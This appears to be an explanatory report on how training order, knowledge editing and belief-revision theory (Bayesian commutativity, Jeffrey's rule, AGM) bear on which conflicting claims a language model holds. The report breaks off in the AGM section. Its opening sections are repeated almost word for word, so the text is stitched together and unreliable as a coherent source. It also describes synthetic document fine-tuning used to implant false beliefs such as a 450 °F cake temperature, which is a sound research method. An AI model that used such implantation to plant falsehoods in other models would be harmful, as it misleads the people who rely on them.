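# How training order should and does affect which conflicting beliefs a language model holds

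## What it means for training to give a model conflicting beliefs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and almost everything it can state about the world comes from its training documents. Those documents contradict each other because facts change, reporters make mistakes, and developers update finished models with newer text or fixes to particular answers. When two texts conflict, the order in which the model is trained on them (its training order) can affect which claim it later repeats. How much the order should matter is a question about rational belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without settling.

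Suppose a model is trained first on articles in which Lind chairs a company, then on articles in which Okafor chairs it. A user later asks who the chair is. The articles could differ for at least three reasons. Okafor may have replaced Lind. The early articles may have been wrong, and Okafor was chair all along. Or the later articles may be wrong, and Lind is still chair.

| What happened | Chair when the early articles came out | Chair now |
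|---|---|---|
| Okafor succeeded Lind | Lind | Okafor |
| The early articles were wrong | Okafor | Okafor |
| The later articles were wrong | Lind | Lind |

Each row calls for different beliefs, although the training order is the same in all of them. A model that always believed the last claim it was trained on would name the current chair correctly in two of the rows. But if Okafor did succeed Lind, the model also needs to remember that Lind used to be chair. A rule based only on training order can't produce the right beliefs in every row.

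### How training changes a model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) lists these as pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Pretraining is by far the largest stage. It uses web pages, scientific documents and code, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fabre and colleagues pretrained their own six-billion-weight models on 2.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions, partly by rewarding answers that people rate well. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

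A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities for the next token. At each training step, the training program calculates which direction to change each weight to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then changes the weight slightly in that direction. Together, these directions form the gradient, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the changes. The procedure doesn't check whether new text is true or compare it with earlier training text.

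Zhao and Zhu (2026) give a similar example to Lind and Okafor's in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies whose subjects change jobs over the years, and then corrected individual facts. In one example, the model's most probable answer for John Ivy Bi's employer in 2020 is Google, and the correction consists of training on a sentence that places him at PepsiCo. Each gradient step raises the probability of PepsiCo. Since probabilities must add up to one, the other answers must lose probability, and Google has the most probability to lose. Zhao and Zhu stop when PepsiCo overtakes Google, typically after 50 to 120 steps depending on the model, but Google can still have a large share of the probability at that point.

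Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. In the standard setup, described in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), an editor writes the fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*) and adjusts the weights until the model completes the sentence with the new object. Sometimes the editor does this with brief fine-tuning. Mechanistic editing methods instead find and alter the parts of the network that seem to store the fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning is a more laborious alternative, in which another model writes many articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the claim as true, and the model being edited is trained on them.

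Of these methods, a single-sentence edit gives the model the least information. It contains a prompt and the desired completion, with no author, date or evidence, so an edit that replaces Lind with Okafor fits every row of the table. Hase and colleagues argue that this leaves the goal of editing undefined. Developers want to be able to correct any error in a model, however deep, but they also want the model to resist false claims from untrustworthy people. These aims call for opposite responses to the same edit, and the usual tests do not distinguish between them.

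### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and defends it across many prompts, rather than just giving one correct completion.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned roughly this idea into a set of tests. They implanted false claims in a model, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To see whether the claim generalized, they gave the model tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To see whether it was robust, they told the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property such as truth from the model's internal activations, to check whether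 the implanted claim resembled things the model had learned in the normal way. The equivalent for the running example would be to ask the model to draft a letter to the head of the board, see whose name it puts at the top, and then tell it the name is wrong.

These tests can give different results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it. Whether this model believes in inverse-cube gravity has no clear yes-or-no answer, so it seems better to treat belief as a matter of degree.

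None of this requires a view on consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out the dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. In the narrow version, these don't include dispositions to have conscious experiences.

There is also reasonable evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing language models. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, larger models give consistent answers to related questions more often than smaller ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers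 and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, while weaker models did much worse. Because the prompt contained the facts of each case, the result supports talk of belief in general more than any claim about a name stored in the weights.

Some philosophers and computer scientists remain unconvinced that language models have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and leaves open the possibility that no representation in current models meets them. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language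 Models*, prefers the term "quasi-beliefs", and attributes them to the entity that exists within a particular conversation, not to the model in the abstract.

Hase and colleagues raise the most direct doubts about whether a model can revise its beliefs. A model trained on text by millions of authors may be less like an agent than a simulator of agents, able to produce what a Lind-era author or an Okafor-era author would write without holding either view itself. An edit would then not change any particular agent's beliefs. Or the model may be more like a database, whose contradictions are the fault of whoever filled it. They grant that post-training pushes models toward truthful and consistent answers, but nobody knows how far. They also worry that pretraining uses a fixed body of text and never requires the model to take in news about a changing world, so there is little reason to expect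 a few more gradient steps to produce anything like rational revision. This worry seems to me the hardest to dismiss in practice, whichever description of the model is right.

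## What it means for training to give a model conflicting beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and almost everything it can state about the world comes from its training documents. Those documents contradict each other because facts change, reporters make mistakes, and developers return to a finished model to add newer text or fix particular answers. When two texts conflict, the order in which the model is trained on them (its training order) can affect which claim it later repeats. How much training order should matter is a question about rational belief revision, which philosophers have worked on for decades without settling.

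A model might be trained early on articles in which someone named Lind chairs a company, and later on articles in which Okafor chairs the same company. A user then asks who the chair is. There are at least three possible explanations for the conflicting articles. Lind may have stepped down and Okafor taken over. The early articles may have been wrong, and Okafor was chair all along. Or the later articles may be wrong, and Lind never left.

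| What happened | Chair when the early articles came out | Chair now |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor succeeded Lind | Lind | Okafor |
| The early articles were wrong | Okafor | Okafor |
| The later articles were wrong | Lind | Lind |

The rows all differ even though the training order is the same in each, so no rule based on training order alone can get everything right. A model that always believed what it was trained on last would name the current chair correctly in two of the rows. But if Okafor did succeed Lind, the model also needs to retain that Lind was the chair before, so that it can answer questions about the past.

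### How training changes a model

Developers usually train a model in three stages, called pretraining, mid-training and post-training (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*). Pretraining lays the foundation for what the model knows, using vast amounts of web pages, scientific documents and code. Fabre and colleagues pretrained their own six-billion-weight models on 2.5 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions, partly by rewarding answers that people rate well. Fine-tuning means any further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

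A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities for the next token. At each training step, the training program calculates which direction to change each weight to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. The gradient is the full set of these directions, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. The procedure doesn't check whether a new sentence is true or whether it contradicts an earlier one.

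Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, give an example similar to Lind and Okafor's. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies whose subjects change jobs over the years, and then corrected individual facts. In one example, the model's most probable answer for where John Ivy Bi worked in 2020 is Google, and they correct it by training on a sentence that puts him at PepsiCo. Each gradient step raises the probability of PepsiCo. Since probabilities must add up to one, the combined probability of the other answers falls, and Google's can fall the furthest because it starts highest. Zhao and Zhu stop when PepsiCo overtakes Google, typically after 50 to 120 steps depending on the model, but Google can still have a large share of the probability at that point.

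Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an editor writes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*) and adjusts the weights until the model completes the sentence with the new object. Sometimes the editor does this by brief fine-tuning. Mechanistic editing methods instead find the parts of the network that seem to store the fact and alter those. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which takes more work, has another model write thousands of articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the claim as true, and then trains the original model on them.

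A single-sentence edit consists of a prompt and the desired completion, with no author, date or evidence attached, so an edit that replaces Lind with Okafor fits every row of the table. Hase and colleagues argue that this leaves the goal undefined. Developers want to be able to correct a model however deep the error goes, but they also want it to resist false claims from people it has no reason to trust. Those aims require opposite responses to the same edit, and the usual tests do not distinguish between them.

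### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's beliefs are the claims it asserts, reasons from and defends across many prompts, so a single correct completion does not count as a belief.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned roughly this idea into a set of tests. Among other false claims, they trained a model to believe that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested whether the claim generalized by giving the model tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They tested whether it was robust by telling the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also checked whether the implanted claim resembled genuine knowledge, using a probe, which is a simple classifier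 that estimates a property such as truth from the model's internal activations. In the running example, the equivalent would be to ask the model to draft a letter to the head of the board, see whose name it puts at the top, and then tell it the name is wrong.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it. Whether the model believes the law has no clear yes-or-no answer, so it seems better to treat belief as a matter of degree.

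None of this requires a view on consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. The narrow version of that account excludes dispositions to have conscious experiences.

There is also reasonable evidence that the word "belief" is useful. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, larger models answered related questions consistently more often than smaller ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings, including deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable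 models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. However, the prompt included the details of each case, so the result supports talk of belief in general more than it supports any claim about a name stored in the weights.

Many people still object to the word "belief". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that terms like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief, and leaves open the possibility that no representation in a language model meets them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-beliefs", which he attributes to an entity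 tied to a particular conversation rather than to the model in the abstract.

The doubts most relevant to belief revision come from Hase and colleagues. A model trained on text by many authors may be more like a simulator of agents than an agent. It could then produce what a writer who trusts Lind's claim to the post would write, and what a writer who trusts Okafor's would write, without holding either view, and it would be unclear whose belief an edit had changed. Or the model may be more like a database, in which case whoever filled it is responsible for its contradictions. They grant that post-training pushes models toward truthful and consistent answers, but nobody knows how far. They also point out that pretraining uses a fixed body of text and never requires the model to take in news about a changing world. So whether or not we call what the model holds "beliefs", there is little reason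 to expect a few more gradient steps to trigger anything like rational revision.

### Conflict in the weights and conflict with the prompt

Training put both names, Lind and Okafor, in the model's weights, so the conflict is within the model. Researchers call this intra-memory conflict. In context-memory conflict, by contrast, the weights favor one answer and the prompt supplies another. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example: Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a user can state that result at the start of a prompt to a model trained before the final. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so in a new conversation without that sentence, the model answers Argentina again.

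Most of the research is about conflict between what a model has memorized and what its prompt says, and its findings should be applied to training with care. One finding is still a useful warning against inferring a belief from a single phrasing. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts that opened with a false statement and then asked about the same fact. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on its memorized answer by 80 percentage points or more.

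Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested directly for conflict within the weights in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They wrote pairs of biographies for 1,000 fictional people, identical except for one fact such as the person's university or employer, and added 1,000 people with a single biography each. They continued pretraining four existing models on this set, and trained comparison models on the same set without the contradicting biographies. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, both the conflicted model and the comparison model grew steadily more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the comparison model kept converging while the conflicted model became less certain. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts. Both biographies were in the same training set, so a conflict can arise without either version coming from a later stage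 of training.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) sorts facts into static ones, temporal ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on viewpoint. These categories only partly match the table above. Who chairs a company is a temporal fact, but two articles may disagree about it because a reporter got the name wrong, so knowing the kind of fact isn't enough to tell why the articles disagree.

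### Events, writing and training

Three orders are easy to confuse: the order in which events happened, the order in which texts about them were written, and the order in which a model trains on those texts. Lind was chair before Okafor, but a journalist might publish a long profile of Lind's years as chair well after the notice of Okafor's appointment. The training order depends on how the developer feeds in the data and need not match either of the other two.

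Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so the model sees it in random order. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces this habit to classical statistics, where assuming that examples are randomly ordered makes proofs tractable. Shuffling also removes any clue to a text's date that the order might have given, and *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that a standard model has no information about which text is new and which is old.

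When a model names Lind years after Okafor took over, repetition is a better first guess at the cause than training order. Fabre and colleagues trained a model on shuffled web snapshots from 2020 to 2024 and asked it multiple-choice questions about facts that change from year to year. Its accuracy peaked for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training data included that year. They suggest that this may be because old pages stay online and turn up again in each new snapshot. A long-serving chair may therefore have far more pages in the data than a recent successor.

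When they trained a similar model on the snapshots in date order, it was most accurate about the year just before its data ended, but its older knowledge suffered somewhat. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ordered data ran from 2018 to 2025. Zhao and Zhu made a cleaner comparison by training models on exactly the same records in either date order or random order. The ordered models did best on the most recent period and poorly on the others, while the shuffled models did reasonably well on every period.

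Training order matters when somebody imposes one. In ordinary practice, this happens mostly between stages, when fine-tuning or editing follows pretraining. Experimenters can also impose an order on purpose. For example, *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) fine-tuned one model in six successive stages on data that did not indicate the order of the stages.

### A toy rule for how order enters the weights

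Let p be the probability a model gives to Lind being chair. After each report, p moves by a fixed fraction η of the distance to what the report supports:

p ← p + η(x − p)

Here x is 1 for a report naming Lind and 0 for one naming Okafor. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a report from k steps back a weight of η(1 − η)^k. With η = 0.1, the newest report (k = 0) has weight 0.1 and one from ten steps back has about 0.035.

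If p starts at 0, twenty reports for Lind raise it to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. Five reports for Okafor then multiply it by 0.9^5, which lowers it to about 0.52. In the reverse order, the five Okafor reports have no effect because p is already 0, and the twenty Lind reports raise it to 0.88. Simple counting would give 20/25, or 0.80, in either order. The Okafor reports are a fifth of the evidence, but they have 41 percent of the weight when they come last. This is a recency effect, meaning that the same information has more weight when it comes later.

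The effect depends on η staying fixed. If the nth report moves p by only 1/n of the distance, every report ends up with equal weight and p ends at 0.80 in any order. Real training falls between these two cases. Fabre and colleagues, for example, finished training each of their models with 30,000 steps over which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. According to the toy rule, this should reduce the advantage of arriving last.

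The toy rule illustrates the idea but does not model a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer has no single number for Lind. It uses the same weights for many facts, so a training step on one sentence can disturb the answers to others. The speed of change also isn't fixed in advance. Zhao and Zhu found that models trained in date order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained on shuffled text, mainly because the same kind of correction produced a larger gradient in them. In terms of the toy rule, the order of earlier training had changed η.

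Four views disagree about where p ought to end up:

- Order should make no difference, so the same twenty-five reports deserve the same answer in any sequence, as they would get under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence.
- The latest information should win, which means Okafor in one sequence and Lind in the other.
- Well-established beliefs should resist, so that after twenty reports for Lind it takes more than five to put Okafor in the chair.
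- Order should count only as evidence about when a text was written and how far to trust its source, and p should depend on whether Lind stepped down or somebody got the name wrong.

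## The view that order should make no difference

On the view that order should make no difference, what it is reasonable to believe depends on the total evidence, not on the order in which it arrives. Suppose two people read the same twenty-five reports about who chairs a company, one starting with the reports supporting Lind and the other with those supporting Okafor. They finish with the same evidence. If only one of them then believes that Lind is chair, the difference comes from the order in which they happened to read the reports, which has nothing to do with who chairs the company.

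### The argument from total evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends this idea in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), where he calls it the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. An operation is commutative if swapping its inputs leaves the result unchanged, as with addition. Kelly applies the principle only to cases where reasonable belief depends on total evidence, and holds that how someone came by the evidence is then irrelevant.

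Kelly's main illustration is a kind of dogmatist that Saul Kripke described. The dogmatist believes some hypothesis, infers that any evidence against it must be misleading, and concludes that it is safe to ignore such evidence. Kelly imagines a dogmatist who starts with no opinion and consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. The dogmatist ends up believing whichever authority spoke first, even if the dogmatist visited that authority first only because their office was closer. A self-aware dogmatist would have to admit that visiting the other office first would have produced the opposite belief.

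Kelly credits Gilbert Harman with finding the flaw in the dogmatist's reasoning. Someone with good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to predict that future evidence against it will be misleading. But once that evidence arrives, they may no longer have good reason to believe the claim, and then they have no basis for the prediction either.

Kelly uses the same argument against a milder policy, which discounts contrary evidence instead of ignoring it. Under this policy, whichever half of a mixed body of evidence comes first gets full weight and becomes the reason for discounting the other half.

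Favoring the latest evidence is just as vulnerable. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* raises the problem for the view that people should move toward the opinions of equally competent peers who disagree with them. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and averages their opinion with each peer's in turn, which is the toy rule with η set to 1/2. If they meet a peer at 0.9 and then one at 0.1, they move to 0.7 and then 0.4. In the reverse order, they move to 0.3 and then 0.6. Averaging all three opinions at once gives 0.5 and avoids the problem.

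Kelly does think that order can matter indirectly. Someone who already believes that capital punishment deters murder will look harder for other explanations when a study suggests that it doesn't. They may find a good one that a person who read the same studies in the opposite order would miss. How strongly data support a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about, so Kelly says that these two people have the same data but different total evidence, in a broad sense. He adds that people who learn about this uneven scrutiny should lower their confidence in beliefs that have probably benefited from it.

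This exception probably justifies few of the differences that training order causes in language models. It covers a reader who discovers something along the way, such as a rival explanation, and could cite it as a reason. Suppose two models are trained on the same articles in different orders, and they name different people as chair only because the last articles had more effect on the weights. Neither model has a reason for its answer that the other lacks.

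### How commutativity follows from Bayes' rule

Let L be the hypothesis that Lind is chair and O the hypothesis that Okafor is, and assume that one of them is true. For a report E, Bayes' rule gives

P(L | E) = P(E | L) P(L) / P(E)

and the same formula with O in place of L. Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(E):

P(L | E) / P(O | E) = [P(L) / P(O)] × [P(E | L) / P(E | O)]

The odds on Lind after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if Lind were chair than if Okafor were. Each further report multiplies the odds again, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product.

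For example, if the odds start even, and one report favors Lind 4 to 1 while an independent one favors Okafor 9 to 1, the odds on Lind become 1 × 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13.

| Report read first | Probability of Lind at the start | After one report | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one favoring Lind | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| The one favoring Okafor | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Two reports are independent if, once we know who is chair, the content of one gives no information about the content of the other. Without independence, order still makes no difference, but the ratio for each new report has to take into account the reports already read. Suppose a second newspaper also favors Lind 4 to 1. If its reporters investigated separately, the odds on Lind rise to 16/9, which puts Lind ahead with a probability of 0.64. If they copied the first newspaper, their article would have been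 the same whoever was chair, so its ratio is 1 and Lind's probability stays at 0.31. A rule that counts copies as separate evidence can therefore pick the wrong chair even if order makes no difference to its answer.

A reader who has two articles, one dated 2019 that names Lind and one dated 2024 that names Okafor, should reach the same conclusion whichever they read first. Swapping the dates, however, would change the evidence. Statisticians call observations exchangeable if permuting them leaves their joint probability the same, and *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) notes that under this assumption successive Bayesian updates give the same result whatever order the data come in. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives the example of estimating the mix of birds in an area from two counts taken a year apart. The order of the counts makes no difference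 to the final estimate. That is reasonable if the mix of birds is stable, but exchangeability is a bad assumption for facts that change.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Bayes' rule requires some piece of evidence that the reader is certain of. A blurry photograph of the nameplate on the chair's door might make someone fairly confident that it reads "Lind" without giving them any new sentence to be certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization. The person first settles on new probabilities for the claims that the experience directly affects. They then work out the probability of any other claim A, such as that Lind will sign the annual report:

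P_new(A) = P_new(L) × P_old(A | L) + P_new(O) × P_old(A | O)

The rule leaves the probability of A given L, and of A given O, exactly as they were. Philosophers call this condition rigidity.

Suppose one photograph leaves the person at 0.8 for Lind, and another then leaves them at 0.3. They finish at 0.3, but if the same two numbers came in the other order, they would finish at 0.8. The last input alone determines where they finish, however good the earlier photograph was.

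Order can also make a difference when the inputs are about separate questions. The mathematician Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, reworks an example of Jeffrey's with four possibilities, which could be these:

| | Company is merging | Company is not merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lind is chair | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Okafor is chair | 0.4 | 0.3 |

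One input sets the probability of Lind to 0.5, and another sets the probability of a merger to 0.5. If the Lind input comes first, the merger input then shifts the probability of Lind to about 0.49. If the Lind input comes last, the probability of Lind ends at 0.5 and that of the merger at about 0.45. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that such inputs give the same result in either order only when updating on either question leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged.

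The order effect goes away if the inputs are strengths of evidence instead of final probabilities. Evidence that would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and evidence that would lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/7. Applying both to even odds gives odds of 12/7, or a probability of about 0.63, in either order.

More than one answer satisfies commutativity. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests combining incompatible inputs jointly, as a mixture, instead of applying them in sequence. An equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55 in either order.

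### Whether this is a defect in Jeffrey's rule

Several philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Bas van Fraassen, have objected to Jeffrey's rule because its result can depend on the order of the inputs. Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to rewrite it using ratios of new to old odds, so that identical inputs give the same result in either order. Field took these ratios to express the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber replied in 1980 that repeated exposure to one stimulus, such as ten glances at the same blurry photograph, would then push a person toward certainty.

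Marc Lange (2000) agrees that the order of evidence should make no difference but denies that Jeffrey's rule violates this. A photograph that lowers someone's probability for Lind from 0.8 to 0.3 must be stronger evidence than one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, because it has to outweigh earlier evidence for Lind. Lange argues that these are therefore different experiences, so swapping the two final probabilities doesn't swap the evidence.

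Wagner, in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), states the point more exactly. Learning the same thing means having the same Bayes factor (the ratio of new odds to old odds), not ending with the same probability. In the example, the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 takes the odds from 4 to 3/7, a factor of 3/28. Someone who meets that evidence first goes from 0.5 to about 0.10. The other photograph then multiplies the odds by 4, which brings the probability to 0.3, as in the original order.

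According to Wagner's *Postscript*, Rudolf Carnap had already pointed out the underlying mistake in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, explaining that a final probability reflects all of a person's evidence, not only the latest piece. Wagner also drops Field's assumption that the stimulus alone determines the factor. This suggests an answer to Garber, since a second glance from which a person learns nothing new should have a factor of 1.

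The right choice of units is not obvious, and Jeffrey at one stage measured strength by the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of the ratio of new to old odds. But no evidence can double a probability already above one half, and in Jeffrey's own example, reversing the order produces intermediate "probabilities" that add up to more than one. Jeffrey later repaired the calculation but never discussed the problem in print, which is why Wagner wrote the *Postscript*.

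Jonathan Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, raises a problem that seems deeper. How much a photograph should change someone's opinion depends on their background beliefs, such as whether anybody has doctored it. Suppose that at first the probability of doctoring is the same whether Lind or Okafor is chair. The photograph then raises the probability that Lind is chair to 0.8. By rigidity, the probabilities of doctoring given Lind and given Okafor don't change, so they remain equal. Doctoring is therefore irrelevant to who is chair, and learning that the photograph is fake leaves Lind at 0.8, which is absurd. Weisberg argues that Jeffrey's rule cannot both commute and let the force of evidence depend on background beliefs, and that rigidity causes the problem. Fixing the strength of each input in advance makes the rule commute, but it also removes any remaining sensitivity to background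 beliefs.

Philosophers are still working on alternatives. Yablo (2026) proposes a non-rigid rule in *Fine-Grained Evidence* for cases in which someone learns that a claim is true and also changes their mind about what makes it true. In the running example, a farewell article about Lind and a published correction could both establish that Okafor is chair, but the article would suggest that Okafor succeeded Lind, while the correction would suggest that the early reports were wrong.

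Text makes much of this easier to avoid, because a reader can be certain that an article names Okafor while doubting that the article is right. The reader can then treat the fact that a particular source published these words as the evidence, and apply Bayes' rule to it directly. The likelihood ratio can allow for the chance of a hoax, and the order of reading no longer affects the result. The difficulty returns if someone turns the article into an instruction to believe in Okafor to a given degree.

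Knowledge edits are often instructions of this kind. When Zhao and Zhu train a model until PepsiCo overtakes Google, they specify where the model should end up, not how strong the new evidence is. This can be sensible. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief, while a commutative rule from Judea Pearl is for improving one. A developer has good reason to specify the final answer after weighing all the evidence and finding that Okafor is chair, but not after merely seeing one more article, although the edit looks the same in both cases.

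### What a model would have to keep

To apply Bayes' rule to the chair question, a model would need to estimate the likelihood of each report if Lind were chair and its likelihood if Okafor were. A gradient step instead depends on the probability the model assigns to the next token. If the model has no further information about the sources, the same sentence could change the weights by similar amounts whether it came from a company register or a careless blog.

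The model would also need a record of past evidence, or a summary good enough to replace one. For independent reports on a single question, the current odds are enough to process the next report correctly, but not to reassess an old one. Suppose a reader who gives Lind a probability of 4/13 learns that the report favoring Okafor was a hoax. They should remove its factor of 1/9 and return to odds of 4 to 1 on Lind. But they can't work this out from 4/13 alone, because two weak reports, each favoring Okafor 3 to 2, would have produced the same number.

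Losing evidence can make order matter even if every step is reasonable. A model that learns a website is unreliable before training on its articles could, in principle, discount them during training. If it trains on the articles first, it has to find and undo their influence later, which may be impossible if the weights no longer contain any trace of which beliefs came from that site. A person who kept notes on their sources could discount the articles in either order.

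It's unclear how much of this information a model's weights retain. Fabre and colleagues trained their models on more than 400 tokens per weight, so the weights can't contain a complete transcript of training, but they could still hold much more than a single number for each question.

Kelly does not count facts of which a person is completely unaware as part of their total evidence. So if two training orders leave two models with different things in memory, the models arguably have different total evidence, and Kelly's principle allows them to disagree. To be useful for training, the view that order should make no difference has to cover all the documents a developer used, including those that left no recoverable trace in the model.

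Defenders of the view can reply that commutativity is a standard for a model's final beliefs, so the model doesn't have to store likelihoods or multiply odds. It meets the standard if training it on the same documents in another order would have produced the same beliefs. A developer could check this by training it both ways, though that would be expensive. Some very simple procedures meet the standard, such as the toy rule with steps of 1/n, which needs only the current average and a count of the reports so far.

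This reply seems right, but the standard it defends is weak. A model that assigned 0.5 to every claim would meet it, and so would one that counted every copy of an article as new evidence. Matching the Bayesian answer would be a much stricter standard, and applying it would require specifying the likelihoods. Researchers can do that in artificial settings, as Hase and colleagues did to test edited models, but not for every document on the web.

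### What shuffling the training data would achieve

Shuffling gives every document the same chance of coming late in training. Averaged over many shuffles, no claim gains from its position, which is roughly what supporters of the view want. But a developer normally trains one model on one shuffle. Under the toy rule with η = 0.1, shuffling the twenty reports for Lind and five for Okafor gives an average of about 0.74 for Lind, but a single shuffle could give anything from 0.52 to 0.88. A smaller η would narrow that range.

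Shuffling does not correct how much weight each report gets in training. Ten copies of an article are still ten training examples, and a hoax can have as much influence as an entry in a company register. Removing duplicates and filtering out bad sources would probably improve a model's accuracy more than a better shuffle would.

Someone can accept that shuffling hides when texts were written and still think order should make no difference, because a developer who wants the model to use dates can write them into the documents.

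The main practical limit is that a developer can only shuffle documents that already exist. If Okafor's appointment comes after pretraining, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch on the old and new text together to treat the news like any other document. Mixing a sample of old articles into the later training approximates this with less compute. Training on the new articles alone puts them last, and the developer then has to decide whether the latest information deserves the advantage this may give it.

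## The view that the latest information should win

On this view, new information should replace whatever it contradicts, so a model should believe whichever articles it was trained on last.

The standard logical theory of belief revision includes a version of this view, though it seems a poor policy for anyone who reads the news. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory in 1985, and it is called AGM after their initials. Under one of its rules, the success postulate, someone who revises their beliefs by a claim always ends up believing the claim.

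### AGM theory

AGM theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from it. A sentence is either in this belief set or not, so there are no degrees of belief. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, and the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested thinking of K as what a person is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change a belief set:

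- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. A reader who learns that the only article naming Lind as chair was a hoax should stop believing that Lind is chair, but has no reason to conclude that Lind isn't. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies how models respond when a prompt withdraws supporting evidence, and lists unlearning and model editing as related problems for knowledge stored in weights.

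Revision combines the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

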